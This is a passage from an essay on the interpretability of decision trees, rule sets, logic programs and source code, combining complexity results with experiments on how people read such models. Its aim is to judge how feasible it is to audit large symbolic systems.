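Antihydra is fairly easy to understand by the test of comprehensibility used so far. A schoolchild can predict the next number, explain the current score and change the starting value. But no one has been able to determine whether the program ever stops, and an auditor who had to certify that it never does could offer only the coin-flip argument.

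Even a fact about one particular program can be impossible to prove from the standard axioms of set theory. Blanchard and colleagues cite a machine with 748 states that searches for a contradiction in those axioms. If the axioms are consistent, the machine runs forever, but a theorem of Gödel's implies that this cannot be proved from the axioms themselves.

Busy beaver researchers, though, deliberately search for the programs that are hardest to predict, which people writing ordinary software, such as payroll systems, don't do. These machines show that a short program can be hard to predict, but not how often ordinary code is.

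### Ten doors and twenty sensors

In restricted languages every question has an answer, but the answer may be too long to read or take too long to find. Take a burglar alarm for a building with ten doors, each with two sensors, *a* and *b*. The alarm sounds if both sensors at any door are on. As rules, this takes one line per door:

```
IF a1 AND b1 THEN alarm
IF a2 AND b2 THEN alarm
...
IF a10 AND b10 THEN alarm
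OTHERWISE no alarm
```

Now write it as a decision tree that takes the doors in order. It tests a1 and, if that is on, b1. If both are on, the tree ends in "alarm". Otherwise it has to go on to door 2, but door 1 can fail in two ways (a1 off, or a1 on and b1 off), and the tree needs a separate copy of all the remaining tests for each. The number of tests for *n* doors is therefore

T(*n*) = 2 + 2T(*n* − 1), with T(0) = 0, which gives T(*n*) = 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2.

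Two doors need 6 tests, three need 14 and ten need 2,046.

Any tree for this alarm has at least 1,024 endpoints marked "no alarm", whatever the order of its tests. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 situations in which exactly one sensor at each door is on, and the alarm must stay silent in all of them. To rule out a door, the tree has to test the sensor that is off. Any two of these situations have a different sensor off at one or more doors, so they can't share an endpoint.

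The tree's paths can also contain more facts than an explanation needs. Suppose sensor *a* is on at every door, but *b* is on only at door 10. The tree tests all twenty sensors before it ends in "alarm", so someone who asks why the alarm went off and is given the path receives twenty facts, when it would be enough to know that a10 and b10 were on.

Those two facts are a *minimal sufficient reason*, which logicians also call an *abductive explanation*. Write κ for the model and *v* for the case at hand. A set X of the case's features is sufficient if every possible case *x* that agrees with *v* on X gets the same output:

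for all *x*: if *xᵢ* = *vᵢ* for every *i* in X, then κ(*x*) = κ(*v*).

The set is minimal if it stops being sufficient when anyone drops a feature from it.

A minimal reason is not always the smallest one. If a guard can also set off the alarm with a single switch, and the switch and both sensors at door 3 are on, then the switch alone is a minimal reason and so is the pair of sensors. A minimal reason can also be long. When the alarm stays silent, a sufficient reason has to include an "off" sensor at every door, for a total of ten facts, whether it comes from the rules or the tree.

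### Trees and rules learned from data

Trees that software learns from data have the same fault as the artificial alarm example. *On Explaining Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2020) measured the fault in trees produced by two learning programs, IAI and ITI. On a data set about mushrooms, IAI produced a small tree with 20 paths and perfect accuracy, but 80 percent of the paths contained at least one condition that wasn't needed to explain the prediction. On a data set about mortality, ITI produced a tree with 433 paths, and 61 percent of them contained unnecessary conditions. In the worst of these paths, more than half the conditions were unnecessary.

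*On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (2022), by the same three researchers, proves that a path can be longer than the reason it contains by an arbitrarily large factor. It also shows that a computer can remove the unnecessary conditions quickly. The computer drops one condition from the path and checks whether the case could now reach an endpoint with a different answer. If it couldn't, the condition stays out. The computer then does the same for each remaining condition. On the long alarm path, this leaves a10 and b10. For the trees that IAI learned, the process took 0.06 seconds on average. Someone with only a printout would have to do the same work by hand, and each check can involve the whole tree.

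Rules seem to avoid this problem, since any alarm rule that applies is already a minimal reason. Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025) give sufficient conditions for this in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*. When each condition in a rule fixes the value of one feature, a person can read the explanation directly from the rule if no two rules with different answers can apply to the same case and no rule contains a redundant condition.

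Their small example breaks both requirements. One rule predicts class 1 for anything with a salary above 0, an age above 10, the colour blue, a weight above 80 and a size other than 140. Another predicts class 0 if the size is above 120 and the weight is below 85. A blue case with a salary, a size of 150 and a weight of 83 satisfies both rules, so a reader can't tell from either rule what the model will predict. The age condition is redundant, because in this example only people aged 18 and over have salaries.

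Siala and colleagues then looked for these faults in the output of widely used software. Orange, a data-mining toolkit, learned rule sets that averaged 175 rules. In about half of the pairs of rules with different predictions, both rules could apply to the same case. For Boomer, which learns rules that vote on the answer, the figure was 99 percent.

Boomer's rules overlap by design, because its method, boosting, gets its accuracy by combining many overlapping rules. Its result is therefore not as bad as it looks. But the overlap also means that someone who reads one rule on its own learns very little about what the whole set will predict, however clear the rule is.

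Rules from different endpoints of a single decision tree can't conflict, because each case follows only one path, but they can contain redundant conditions. A condition is redundant if it can be removed because other paths with the same answer already cover the cases it excludes. The researchers could analyse 175 classification trees from the popular library scikit-learn within their one-hour limit. Every tree had at least one redundant condition, and on average a third of the conditions were redundant. IAI, which searches for an optimal tree, produced redundant conditions in 135 of 177 trees, where they made up an average of 10 percent of the conditions.

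Even rules that only explain a black box can contradict one another. The Anchors method explains a single prediction with a rule that is supposedly enough to produce it. Siala and colleagues collected 597 such rules for a neural network that predicts income and found 3,212 pairs in which both rules could apply to the same person but gave opposite answers. These were under 4 percent of all pairs with opposite answers, but a person who received only one of the rules would see no sign of the conflict.

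### Which questions are cheap to answer

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) proposed comparing kinds of model by how hard it is for a computer to answer questions about them. A question is tractable if the time needed to answer it grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. It is NP-hard if a fast general method for answering it would also give fast methods for a huge family of problems, such as timetabling, that nobody knows how to solve quickly. One kind of model is more interpretable than another *with respect to a question* if the question is in a strictly easier class for the first kind than for the second.

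Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, extended the comparison to questions about a model's behaviour over all inputs. Together the results look like this for models with yes-or-no inputs, where "hard" means NP-hard or comparably difficult:

| Question | Decision tree | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are these facts sufficient for the output? | tractable | tractable | hard |
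| How few changes to the input would flip the output? | tractable | tractable | hard |
| What is the smallest sufficient reason? | hard | tractable | harder still |
| Given some facts, how many cases get a "yes"? | tractable | hard | hard |
| Which inputs can ever affect the output? | tractable | hard | hard |

To check whether some facts are enough to settle a decision tree's output, a computer deletes every branch that contradicts them and checks whether the remaining endpoints agree. For a linear model, it gives every other input its least favourable value and checks whether the total still gives the same output. Neither shortcut works for a neural network, because neurons can act as logic gates. Determining whether any input produces a "yes" can therefore be as hard as determining whether a set of logical conditions has a solution.

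The order of the tree and the linear model reverses further down the table. The smallest reason is easy to find in a linear model, because one can rank the inputs by how much damage each would do if it changed and keep the most important ones. But an input can have a weight and still never affect the result. Suppose three inputs are worth 10, 10 and 1 points and the pass mark is 15. The third input never makes a difference, since a case passes only if it has both tens. With hundreds of long, irregular weights, finding the inputs that never affect the result means searching through sums of subsets, and nobody knows a method for this that is always fast, though the search is easy when the weights are small whole numbers.

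Bassan, Amir and Katz also found that, for trees and neural networks, finding the smallest sufficient set of features is harder for a single case than for all cases at once. This seems to conflict with the idea that local explanations are easier, but the global version requires only a list of the inputs that ever matter. For the burglar alarm, that list contains all twenty sensors, and someone who has it still doesn't know what sets off the alarm.

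An ensemble is a group of models that vote, as Boomer's rules do. In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025), Bassan and colleagues showed that explaining an ensemble can be intractable even if every model in it is tiny. It is tractable to explain an ensemble of a few trees, but not one of a few linear models.

A computer can go through every combination of endpoints, taking one from each tree, only when there are few trees. Three trees with 100 endpoints each have a million combinations, which is easily manageable, but fifty such trees have 10¹⁰⁰, which is far too many. Each tree is as readable as before, so the difficulty comes entirely from how the trees combine.

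### Worst cases and readable code

These theorems describe worst cases, and an NP-hard question can be easy for almost every model that people build. Programmers who want others to read their code avoid the complexity that makes it hard by keeping functions short and limiting what each can affect. A result about all possible rule sets is little guide to one that a careful person wrote to be checked. The quick repair of redundant paths suggests that an auditor with a computer can sometimes remove the difficulty in a fraction of a second.

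This reply seems right about well-made code. It is less reassuring about machine-generated systems, because aiming only for accuracy or brevity doesn't push a learning program towards cases that are easy to explain, and Boomer gains accuracy by moving towards cases that are harder to explain.

The tractable entries in the table are also an advantage of trees. An auditor with a tree and a computer can find out exactly how many combinations of facts lead to a refusal, or whether a given fact can ever matter, and no comparably reliable method exists for neural networks in general. But "tractable" is relative to the size of the tree. A neural network can run the burglar alarm with eleven neurons, one for each of the ten doors and one that fires if any of the others does. With a hundred doors, the network needs 101 neurons, while any tree needs at least 2¹⁰⁰ endpoints (more than 10³⁰), which is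 too many to store, so a fast method for analyzing trees would not help.

The theorems are similarly limited in what they can show about people. They can show that no method, human or mechanical, will always work, or that a reader who relies on a tree's paths will sometimes get ten times as many facts as necessary. But they measure difficulty by counting steps, and people find some steps harder than others. Checking 2,046 tests is trivial by the standards of complexity theory, but few readers would finish. An NP-hard question about a set of six short rules might take someone a minute with a pencil. A proof also can't establish whether eighteen unnecessary conditions confuse a reader or reassure her that somebody checked the other nine doors.

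## Experiments on people reading rules, trees and logic programs

Experiments on people reading rules, trees and logic programs measure different things. In some, researchers record how many mistakes people make and how long they take when answering questions about a model. In others, people say which of two models they find clearer or more believable, though they may work faster with the other one.

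*An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) tested business students who had never used decision tables, trees or rules. The students classified cases, checked whether a model agreed with a statement, and decided whether two models were equivalent. They did best with tables in which exactly one column applies to each case, and they also voted tables the easiest to use. These tables can't contain the overlaps that Siala and colleagues found in learned rule sets. Larger models made the students slower, less accurate and less confident, though the pattern was weaker in parts of the study.

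### Eleven trees about animals

Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, varied the size and shape of decision trees while keeping the subject the same. Their trees sorted animals into classes such as mammal, reptile and insect, so nobody needed special knowledge. The 69 respondents were data-mining researchers, computing students and other computer specialists, and 52 of them answered all 98 questions. The eleven main trees had between 3 and 11 endpoints. Accuracy depended heavily on the task:

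| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Classify an animal | 97.6% |
| Check whether the tree agrees with a statement about a class | 96.0% |
| Say which features must change, and which must stay, for an animal to land in another class | 87.7% |
| Find the unusual property that sets a few members of a class apart | 72.8% |

The last task is the closest to global understanding, because the reader has to scan most of the tree. Scores on it also depended most on training. People with a doctorate in data mining got 89 percent right, and students got 64 percent.

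Readers' speed depended most on how far down the tree they had to go to answer the question. The total number of endpoints mattered less than depth when the question concerned a single path, but the difference was smaller for tasks that required using more of the tree. This fits Lipton's suggestion that the length of one path and the size of the whole tree need separate standards. Neither depth nor the number of endpoints had a statistically significant effect on accuracy, but no tree in the experiment was large.

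When respondents rated whole trees, their average ratings had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of endpoints. These ratings are sensible as opinions of a whole tree, but they are poor predictors of how long a particular question will take. Respondents also compared trees in pairs on a scale from −3 to 3. They preferred meaningful names to random ones by an average of 1.54, so Wentworth was right that labels matter to readers. But their preferences were stronger for 4 endpoints over 10 (1.92) and for a drawn tree over the same tree in plain text (2.31). These comparisons are only opinions, and nobody timed the respondents on trees with random names.

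People took longer and made more mistakes when checking a statement that contained a "not", and this effect was larger than that of extra depth, endpoints or branches. Safety specifications contain many such statements because they often describe what a system must not do.

Layout also affects how people read rules. *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021) reports an online experiment in which some participants saw rules with each feature lined up in its own column. Alignment made people much faster without reducing their accuracy, and replacing symbols with small graphics had a more moderate effect. A display program can give an auditor this improvement without changing the rules.

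### The price of a line and the price of a concept

It matters how a rule set grows. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, compared three ways a rule set can grow. They invented rules about which meals or medicines suit particular aliens, so that participants couldn't rely on what they knew about people. Participants saw an alien's situation and a set of rules, then had to choose a suitable meal or medicine, check one the researchers proposed, or say whether changing one fact would alter the answer.

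The rule sets had 2, 5 or 10 lines in one experiment. In another, the researchers introduced 1, 3 or 5 new concepts, each standing for a combination of facts. In the third, facts about the alien appeared 2 to 5 times in the rules. The estimated effects on the time people took to answer correctly were:

| Change to the rules | Medicines | Meals |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +1.2 seconds | +1.0 |
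| One more item in a rule's conclusion | +2.4 | +1.6 |
| One more new concept | +6.0 | +5.9 |
| Writing concepts out in the rules instead of defining them by name | −13.0 | −7.9 |
| One more repetition of a relevant fact | +1.9 | +0.9 |

New concepts clearly slowed people down in both settings. Length had statistically significant effects in only one of them, and repetition had no statistically significant effect.

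The result in the fourth row surprised Lage and colleagues. People were faster when the rule itself contained the condition than when it used a name defined separately. The researchers had expected names to help, since a short name replaces a long condition. They suggest that separate definitions might make the rules harder to scan, or that people would rather work through one long line than two short ones. They also wanted to know whether the result would hold for familiar concepts and for concepts that recur more often.

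That question is very important for Ruthenis's plan, in which readers learn a vast model one definition at a time. Learning a definition takes effort, but knowing it saves effort each time it comes up again. People reading the aliens' rules had little chance to save as much effort as learning the definitions took. A programmer who has used a sorting function for ten years no longer has to work to understand it.

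None of the changes to the rules significantly affected accuracy, perhaps because the researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed. Accuracy did depend on the type of question. In the experiment on length, the odds of correctly answering a "what if this fact were different?" question were about a quarter or a fifth of the odds for a question that only required applying the rules. Auditors need to ask "what if" questions, for example to find out whether a decision would change with the applicant's sex.

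The researchers kept 367 of the 900 people recruited online. Nearly all the others had failed the practice questions, so the results describe people who could already handle small logical rules.

### Why people sometimes like longer models

Allahyari and Lavesson (2011) asked students to compare pairs of trees and rule sets and say which they understood better. For models about labour contracts, which the students were assumed to know something about, they favoured the larger ones. For models about prescribing contact lenses, they favoured the smaller ones. The researchers thought that extra steps might help people who know the subject and burden those who don't. They didn't test whether the students could use the models they preferred.

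Doctors behaved similarly in a 1993 study by Igor Kononenko. They rejected the rules from a decision-tree program as too short and preferred a method that listed every attribute with a weight for or against the diagnosis.

Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, explain the conflict by separating three aspects of interpretability. *Syntactic* interpretability means a person can follow the model and apply it. *Epistemic* interpretability means the model agrees with what the person already knows. A rule that the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even ones is easy to apply, but it conflicts with what people know about weather. *Pragmatic* interpretability means the model serves its purpose. "Tomorrow will be about as warm as today" is clear and agrees with experience, but it hardly explains a forecast.

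Most experiments that favour small models measured the syntactic aspect. The doctors and the students who knew about labour contracts were judging something closer to the other two. These aspects can favour different descriptions. For example, "If it has a trunk, it is an elephant" is enough to pick out elephants among animals. A description that adds tusks, big ears and grey skin takes longer to check, but it fits better with what people know about elephants.

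Fürnkranz and colleagues then tested whether people find shorter rules more plausible. They showed online participants 158 pairs of learned rules and collected 1,002 judgements. In one pair about edible mushrooms, the short rule required only that the mushroom smell of anise, while the long one required broad gills, a smooth stalk above the ring, a single ring and brown spores. The rules in each pair applied to similar numbers of cases, so the longer rule was not necessarily more specific.

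People tended to prefer the longer rules about mushrooms and about the quality of life in cities. Length made no significant difference for rules about traffic accidents or films, and people did not significantly prefer the shorter rules in any subject. The correlation between length and plausibility was 0.37 for mushrooms and 0.20 for cities, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

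Part of this preference may come from misreading the word "and". In everyday English, inviting "friends and colleagues" to a party usually includes people who are only one or the other, but in a rule, "and" means that both conditions must hold. The researchers repeated the experiment with a quiz in which participants had to notice that two conditions could never be true together. Among those who passed, the preference for longer rules disappeared for cities and fell to 0.28 for mushrooms.

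With the new quiz questions, 44 percent of people failed the entry test for mushrooms, compared with 13 percent before. Some may have been careless, but many readers can misunderstand "and" even when a notation defines it exactly.

Unnecessary conditions like those in the long alarm path could therefore slow a reader down and make her more confident. That combination is bad for an auditor because a redundant condition adds no evidence that the rule is right.

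### Seeing the weights and missing the mistake

The usual reason for showing people a model's workings is so that they will notice when it goes wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), a series of experiments with 3,800 participants. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model that used either two features or eight. Some could see the model's weights and others saw a black box, but the predictions were identical. Each participant first guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and estimated the price themselves.

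People who saw a transparent model with two features were best at guessing its predictions, so both transparency and small size helped by the simulation standard. But these people didn't follow the model's advice more closely than the others did. And when the model made a large mistake, people who could see its weights were less able to notice and correct it.

The mistakes came from unusual apartments, such as one with a single bedroom and three bathrooms. A linear model adds the same amount for each bathroom, however odd the combination. A person may realise that something is wrong by looking at the apartment, but may not look at it while busy with the weights. The researchers attributed the effect to roughly this kind of information overload.

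This result doesn't mean that auditors should avoid looking inside models. The participants were pricing apartments one after another, and nobody had asked them to look for faults in the formula. An auditor could spend an afternoon studying the weight for bathrooms and test it on unusual made-up apartments. The experiment does refute, even for a model with two inputs, the common assumption that anyone who can predict a model's output will also catch its errors.

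Clear explanations can also mislead people into drawing conclusions that the explanations don't support. Sokol, Hettiachchi and Sanderson found this when they asked 200 people about several common types of explanation, including a description of the model's structure and a picture of the boundary between its answers. They tested both what people learned from an explanation and whether they knew what it left out.

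### Programs that teach and programs that confuse

A stricter test of a program than readability is whether studying it makes people better at a task. Donald Michie, an AI pioneer, proposed this test in the 1980s under the name *ultra-strong machine learning*. Muggleton and colleagues (2018) tried it with logic programs, which consist of facts and if-then rules about relations. Their participants couldn't work out the target relation from examples alone, but they could apply it correctly to new cases when given the definition that a learning program called Metagol had found.

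This is probably the best experimental support for the view that explicit knowledge can pass from a machine to a person. The definitions were short, though. An earlier experiment in the same paper also found that understanding depended both on the complexity of a program and on whether it contained relations without meaningful names. Such relations arise because the learner invents helpers as it goes, as in this example:

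```
X is a grandparent of Y if p(X, Z) and p(Z, Y)
p(X, Y) if X is the father of Y
p(X, Y) if X is the mother of Y
```

The helper `p` obviously means "parent", and a reader who sees this can stop thinking about fathers and mothers separately. Without `p`, defining grandparents takes four rules, one for each combination of father and mother. Defining great-grandparents takes eight rules without `p` and still only three with it. Going back *n* generations takes 2ⁿ rules without `p` and at most three with it.

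Here an invented concept shortens the text a lot, unlike most of the concepts in the experiment with aliens. Whether it saves the reader effort depends on whether she recognises it. Lage and colleagues mention that Schmid and colleagues found in 2016 that recognisable intermediate concepts could sometimes speed people up. Tan's hope that language models will supply good names therefore has some experimental support, at least for programs of a few lines.

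Ai and colleagues showed in *Beneficial and harmful explanatory machine learning* (2021) that a learned program can also make people worse at a task. Participants learned a simple two-person game, equivalent to noughts and crosses, either by themselves or with explanations from a learned logic program. Some explanations led to significantly better play than unaided learning, but others led to significantly worse play, even though the program behind them was correct.

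To explain the difference, the researchers proposed a "cognitive window" with two bounds. The first concerns how many programs of a given form there are to tell apart. Suppose that each rule follows one of *m* patterns and has up to *j* conditions, and that there are *p* relation names to choose from. A rule then has one name in its conclusion and up to *j* in its conditions, so the number of possible programs with *n* rules is at most

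(*m* × *p*ʲ⁺¹)ⁿ.

Four patterns, ten names and two conditions allow up to 4,000 rules and 64 billion three-rule programs. The proposal is that each group of people has a limit on the number of possible programs, and that a program drawn from a larger set will do harm.

The second bound is that a program can help a person only if running it in their head takes less work than solving the problem with what they already know. For example, a strategy of considering every possible reply to every move in noughts and crosses doesn't help a player, because she could have done that without it.

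Both bounds seem reasonable, and the second explains how a correct, legible program can be useless. But the limit in the first has to be estimated separately for each group of people, and the evidence for the window comes from very simple games, so nobody could yet use it to tell an auditor how many rules are too many. The bounds also assume that people have to learn and remember the program, whereas an auditor can refer to it while working.

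### Four statements that abolish people

Large knowledge bases offer a local explanation called a *justification*, a minimal set of assertions that is enough to produce a given conclusion. It does for assertions what a minimal sufficient reason does for the facts of a case. A knowledge base might contain 300,000 assertions while the justification for one conclusion contains four, which might seem few enough for anyone to follow.

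Horridge and colleagues tested this supposition in *The Cognitive Complexity of OWL Justifications* (2011). OWL is a logical language for writing terminologies and other knowledge bases. One of their examples comes from a knowledge base about films. Slightly simplified, it runs:

1. No person is a movie.
2. Everything with an R rating is a movie.
3. A thing has an R rating if and only if it has a thriller script or *all* its violence levels are high.
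4. Only movies have violence levels.

It follows that there are no people. Suppose there were one. If she has a violence level, she is a movie by the fourth statement. If she has none, then all her violence levels are high, because there are none that aren't high. She is therefore rated R by the third statement, and so is a movie by the second. In both cases she is a movie, which contradicts the first statement.

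Whoever wrote the third statement presumably meant that the film has a violence level and that this level is high. Each line looks harmless, and a reader could study all four for a long time without finding the fault. Mistakes with large consequences have also been found in medical terminologies in use.

Horridge and colleagues built a score to predict how hard a justification would be to understand. It rises with the number of different logical constructions and adds a penalty for traps such as a class that implicitly contains everything. They then asked people who knew OWL to judge whether conclusions followed from sets of statements. The score predicted their mistakes reasonably well. Length alone would have been a poor predictor, since ten statements of the form "every A is a B, every B is a C" are much easier than the four about films.

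So a local explanation can stay short as the system grows and still be beyond its reader.

### Searching for the smallest accurate model

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, accepts that large models are hard to read and concludes that people should look harder for small ones. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she gives an example from criminal justice. The following rules predict whether a defendant in Florida will be arrested again within two years:

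```
IF aged 18 to 20 AND male THEN predict arrest
ELSE IF aged 21 to 23 AND 2 or 3 earlier offences THEN predict arrest
ELSE IF more than 3 earlier offences THEN predict arrest
ELSE predict no arrest
```

A program called CORELS, which Rudin helped to develop, found these rules. They are about as accurate on the Florida data as COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that American courts have used. Anyone can see that they treat young men differently from young women, and object to it.

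Methods of this kind choose the model with the lowest total cost. For a decision tree, the cost can be

share of cases it gets wrong + λ × number of endpoints.

If λ is 0.01, an extra endpoint must correct at least one case in a hundred to be worth adding. The value of λ also limits the search. For a yes-or-no question, a tree with a single endpoint can always give the more common answer, so it is wrong at most half the time and its total penalty (error rate plus λ per endpoint) is at most 0.51. A tree with more than 51 endpoints has a higher penalty even if it makes no mistakes, so the program can skip it. The program rules out many smaller trees by similar arguments, and at the end it can prove that no tree has a lower penalty than the one it found.

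The best small model may not be accurate. Rudin expects it to be, because for many data sets a large number of different models are about equally good, and so many models probably include a simple one. This is most likely where outcomes are noisy. For example, nobody can predict most arrests from a criminal record, so a more complicated model can't be much more accurate than a simple one.

Ordinary learning programs produce rule sets that can be shortened considerably. In his doctoral thesis, Kliegr (2017) adjusted and pruned the conditions in rule sets from a well-known learning method. This reduced the total number of conditions by 53 percent on average across 22 data sets, with about the same accuracy. Such a reduction helps a reader who has forty conditions to check, but it would still leave 470,000 in a set of a million.

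The approach has worked best on tables whose columns already mean something, such as age or the number of earlier offences. It works much less well on raw images or sound, where a single pixel or audio sample means nothing by itself, so Rudin's group builds specially structured neural networks for these. The search can also take impractically long when there are many columns. And the approach can't produce a small, accurate model of a task that involves many separate facts. The smallest accurate model of a country's tax law will be large, as would Byrnes's catalogue of everything a general intelligence knows.

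Where a small model exists, Rudin's advice seems right, and it removes the problem of size. Other problems remain, since Kononenko's doctors might still have rejected the result for being too short, and the people pricing apartments missed errors in a model with two features.

### From ten lines to a million

The rule sets in the alien experiment had at most ten lines, and the largest trees about animals had eleven endpoints. By comparison, the rule sets that Siala and colleagues obtained from Orange averaged 175 rules, and one of the learned trees about mortality had 433 paths. Piltaver and colleagues kept their trees small so that the text would be legible on a screen, and said that people rarely use large trees in practice. They advised caution in applying their conclusions to large trees.

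If the measured rate of a little over a second per line held, a question about 175 rules would take about three minutes longer than a question about almost none. With 5,000 rules it would take about an hour and a half, and with a million it would take seven or eight working weeks. But a straight line through 2, 5 and 10 may stop fitting long before a million. The time could grow faster because readers forget the beginning before they reach the end, or more slowly because they would use a search function and skip most of the rules.

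Accuracy is a more serious problem for an audit. People misclassified 2.4 percent of the animals, which Piltaver and colleagues attributed to random slips. At that rate, someone checking a thousand cases by hand would get about 24 wrong. A second reader could catch most of these errors if the slips were independent, but extra readers wouldn't catch a mistake they all make, such as taking "and" in its everyday sense.

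Some findings probably carry over to larger systems. Depth, negation and unfamiliar concepts are unlikely to become less of a burden in a bigger model, and finding an unusual property is unlikely to become easier than following one path. The exact rates probably don't carry over, partly because the participants had minutes to get used to a model and professionals may have years. The gap between experts and students on the hardest question about animals suggests that training can help a lot.

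Experiments on larger models would settle much of this, but few researchers run experiments with readers at all. *Symbols and Neurons* (Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, 2026) reviewed 273 studies published between January 2017 and June 2025 that used symbolic methods to explain or constrain neural networks. Rules and decision trees were the most common form of explanation, and the reviewers report that "human-subject studies are scarce".

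## Experiments on people reading source code

Researchers have been testing how people read source code for more than forty years. *40 Years of Designing Code Comprehension Experiments* (Wyrich, Bogner and Wagner, 2022) reviewed 95 experiments from 1979 to 2019. Their designs varied greatly, and little basic research had examined whether their results can be compared.

The usual tasks test the abilities that make a system comprehensible. Researchers test prediction by showing people a program and asking what it will print. They test explanation by asking for a summary or asking what a particular line is for, and they test change by having people fix a defect or add a feature. Most also record how long people take.

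Other instruments record effort while people read. Eye trackers show which lines a reader goes back to, and brain scanners show which regions are using more oxygen. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (White, Rose and colleagues, 2026) uses a cheaper method borrowed from research on drivers. A small motor on the reader's arm or shoulder vibrates every three to five seconds, and the reader presses a button each time. Readers respond more slowly when the code takes up more of their attention.

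Measuring time and counting errors can give different results. Shulamyt Ajami, Yonatan Woodbridge and Dror Feitelson had 220 professional programmers interpret short pieces of code. Loops that count down took slightly longer to understand than loops that count up, but loops with unusual start or end points caused many more errors, which timing alone would have missed. In *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension* (2021), Feitelson warns that the choice of code, task and measure can affect what an experiment finds.

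### Full words, single letters and wrong names

Wentworth argued that symbolic models look readable mostly because of their labels. Hofmeister, Siegmund and Holt (2017), in *Shorter Identifier Names Take Longer to Comprehend*, measured how much labels help when 72 professional programmers look for defects in functions of 15 lines. One function was supposed to join two lists of equal length. In simplified form, it did this:

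```
for each position i:
    result[i] = first[i]
    result[i + 1] = second[i]
```

The last line should use `i + length`, so that the second list starts where the first one ends. As it stands, joining 1, 2, 3 to 7, 8, 9 gives 1, 2, 3, 9, 0, 0. Each programmer saw some functions with full words as names, some with abbreviations of about three letters and some with single letters. In the single-letter version, the faulty line was `e[f + 1] = h`.

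When names were full words, people found 0.78 defects a minute, compared with 0.65 for abbreviations and 0.66 for single letters, a gain of about 19 percent. The median time was 84 seconds with full words and about 100 seconds with the other names. The type of name made no significant difference when people were looking for a missing bracket or semicolon, so full words apparently helped them understand the code rather than just scan it. *Descriptive Compound Identifier Names Improve Source Code Comprehension* reports a similar result for 88 Java developers, who found a defect about 14 percent faster when the names were more descriptive.

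By contrast, Never Work in Theory's *Abbreviated vs. Full-Word Identifier Names* (2021) describes tests in which changing the variable names made no significant difference to people's ability to modify the code. Some single-letter names are also meaningful, such as `i` for a position in a loop.

So readers do rely on names, but professionals who lost them took only about a quarter of a minute longer and could still do the job. This is only weak evidence against Wentworth's claim that readers' understanding comes mostly from labels, because the test was much easier than the one he proposed. Every function began with a comment explaining its purpose, and in the versions without words, further comments listed what each name stood for. Readers could therefore look up what a variable meant and never had to work it out from the structure alone. Hofmeister and colleagues also excluded anyone who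 failed to find a defect in three attempts, so their result describes the speed of people who succeeded.

Wrong names should worry an auditor more than missing ones. Eran Avidan and Feitelson gave nine professional developers six methods from real software, with either the original variable names or single letters in their place. For three of the methods, the original names gave no significant advantage. The researchers attributed this to poor or even misleading names, though nine people are too few to show how often this happens. Sarah Fakhoury and colleagues measured oxygen in programmers' brains with near-infrared light and found significantly more mental load when names or comments contradicted what the code did.

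### Small patterns that programmers misread

Code with good names can still mislead people who know the language. In the programming language C, for example, these two lines leave `b` equal to 11 and `a` equal to 12:

```
a = 013;
b = a++;
```

A leading zero tells C that a number is in base eight, so `013` means eleven. The `++` adds one to `a`, but only after `b` has received the old value. This version does the same thing:

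```
a = 11;
b = a;
a = a + 1;
```

In *Understanding misunderstandings in source code*, Gopstein, Iannacone and colleagues (2017) called code patterns that confuse readers "atoms of confusion". They had 73 people work out by hand what small programs would do, with and without each suspected pattern, and confirmed 15 patterns that led to significantly more mistakes. In a second experiment, 43 people worked through longer programs and again made significantly more mistakes with the confusing versions.

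Langhout (2021), in *Atoms of Confusion in Java*, repeated the test on Java code with 132 computer science students. For 7 of the 14 patterns, the students were 2.7 to 56 times more likely to make a mistake than with the plain version.

In *Prevalence of Confusing Code in Software Projects*, Gopstein, Zhou and colleagues (2018) counted these patterns in 14 popular open-source projects, including the Linux kernel. They found millions, an average of one every 23 lines. At that rate, a million lines contain about 43,000, and a reader who misread only one in a hundred would be wrong in more than 400 places, without knowing which.

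This problem is easier to fix than most because a program can find the patterns, as the researchers' count shows, and a programmer can replace them with plainer code. But the plainer code is often longer, as in the example above. That is a difficulty for Ruthenis's plan to make a world model readable by making it as short as possible.

### Certifying readability with a number

It would be very convenient for auditors if a program could measure how readable code is. The best-known candidate is *cyclomatic complexity*, which for ordinary code is

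number of decisions + 1,

where each `if` or loop counts as a decision. A function with three `if`s and one loop scores 5.

*Automatically Assessing Code Understandability* (Scalabrino, Bavota and colleagues, 2019) tested whether any of 121 measures captures how well people understand code. The measures included complexity, existing readability scores, and facts about the documentation and the reader. The researchers had 50 students and 13 professional developers try to understand 50 Java methods, and recorded how well people thought they understood each method, how well they actually did, and how long they took. None of the measures captured understanding.

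Combining measures in a statistical model helped a bit. The title of a reanalysis at MSR 2018, a conference on mining software data, includes the claim "Combined Metrics Matter". But Scalabrino and colleagues concluded that even their combined models were far too inaccurate for practical use.

The experiments on names suggest one reason. Replacing every word with a letter doesn't change the number of decisions, so all three versions of Hofmeister's functions have the same cyclomatic complexity. The confusing and plain versions of the C example also have the same cyclomatic complexity, since neither contains a decision.

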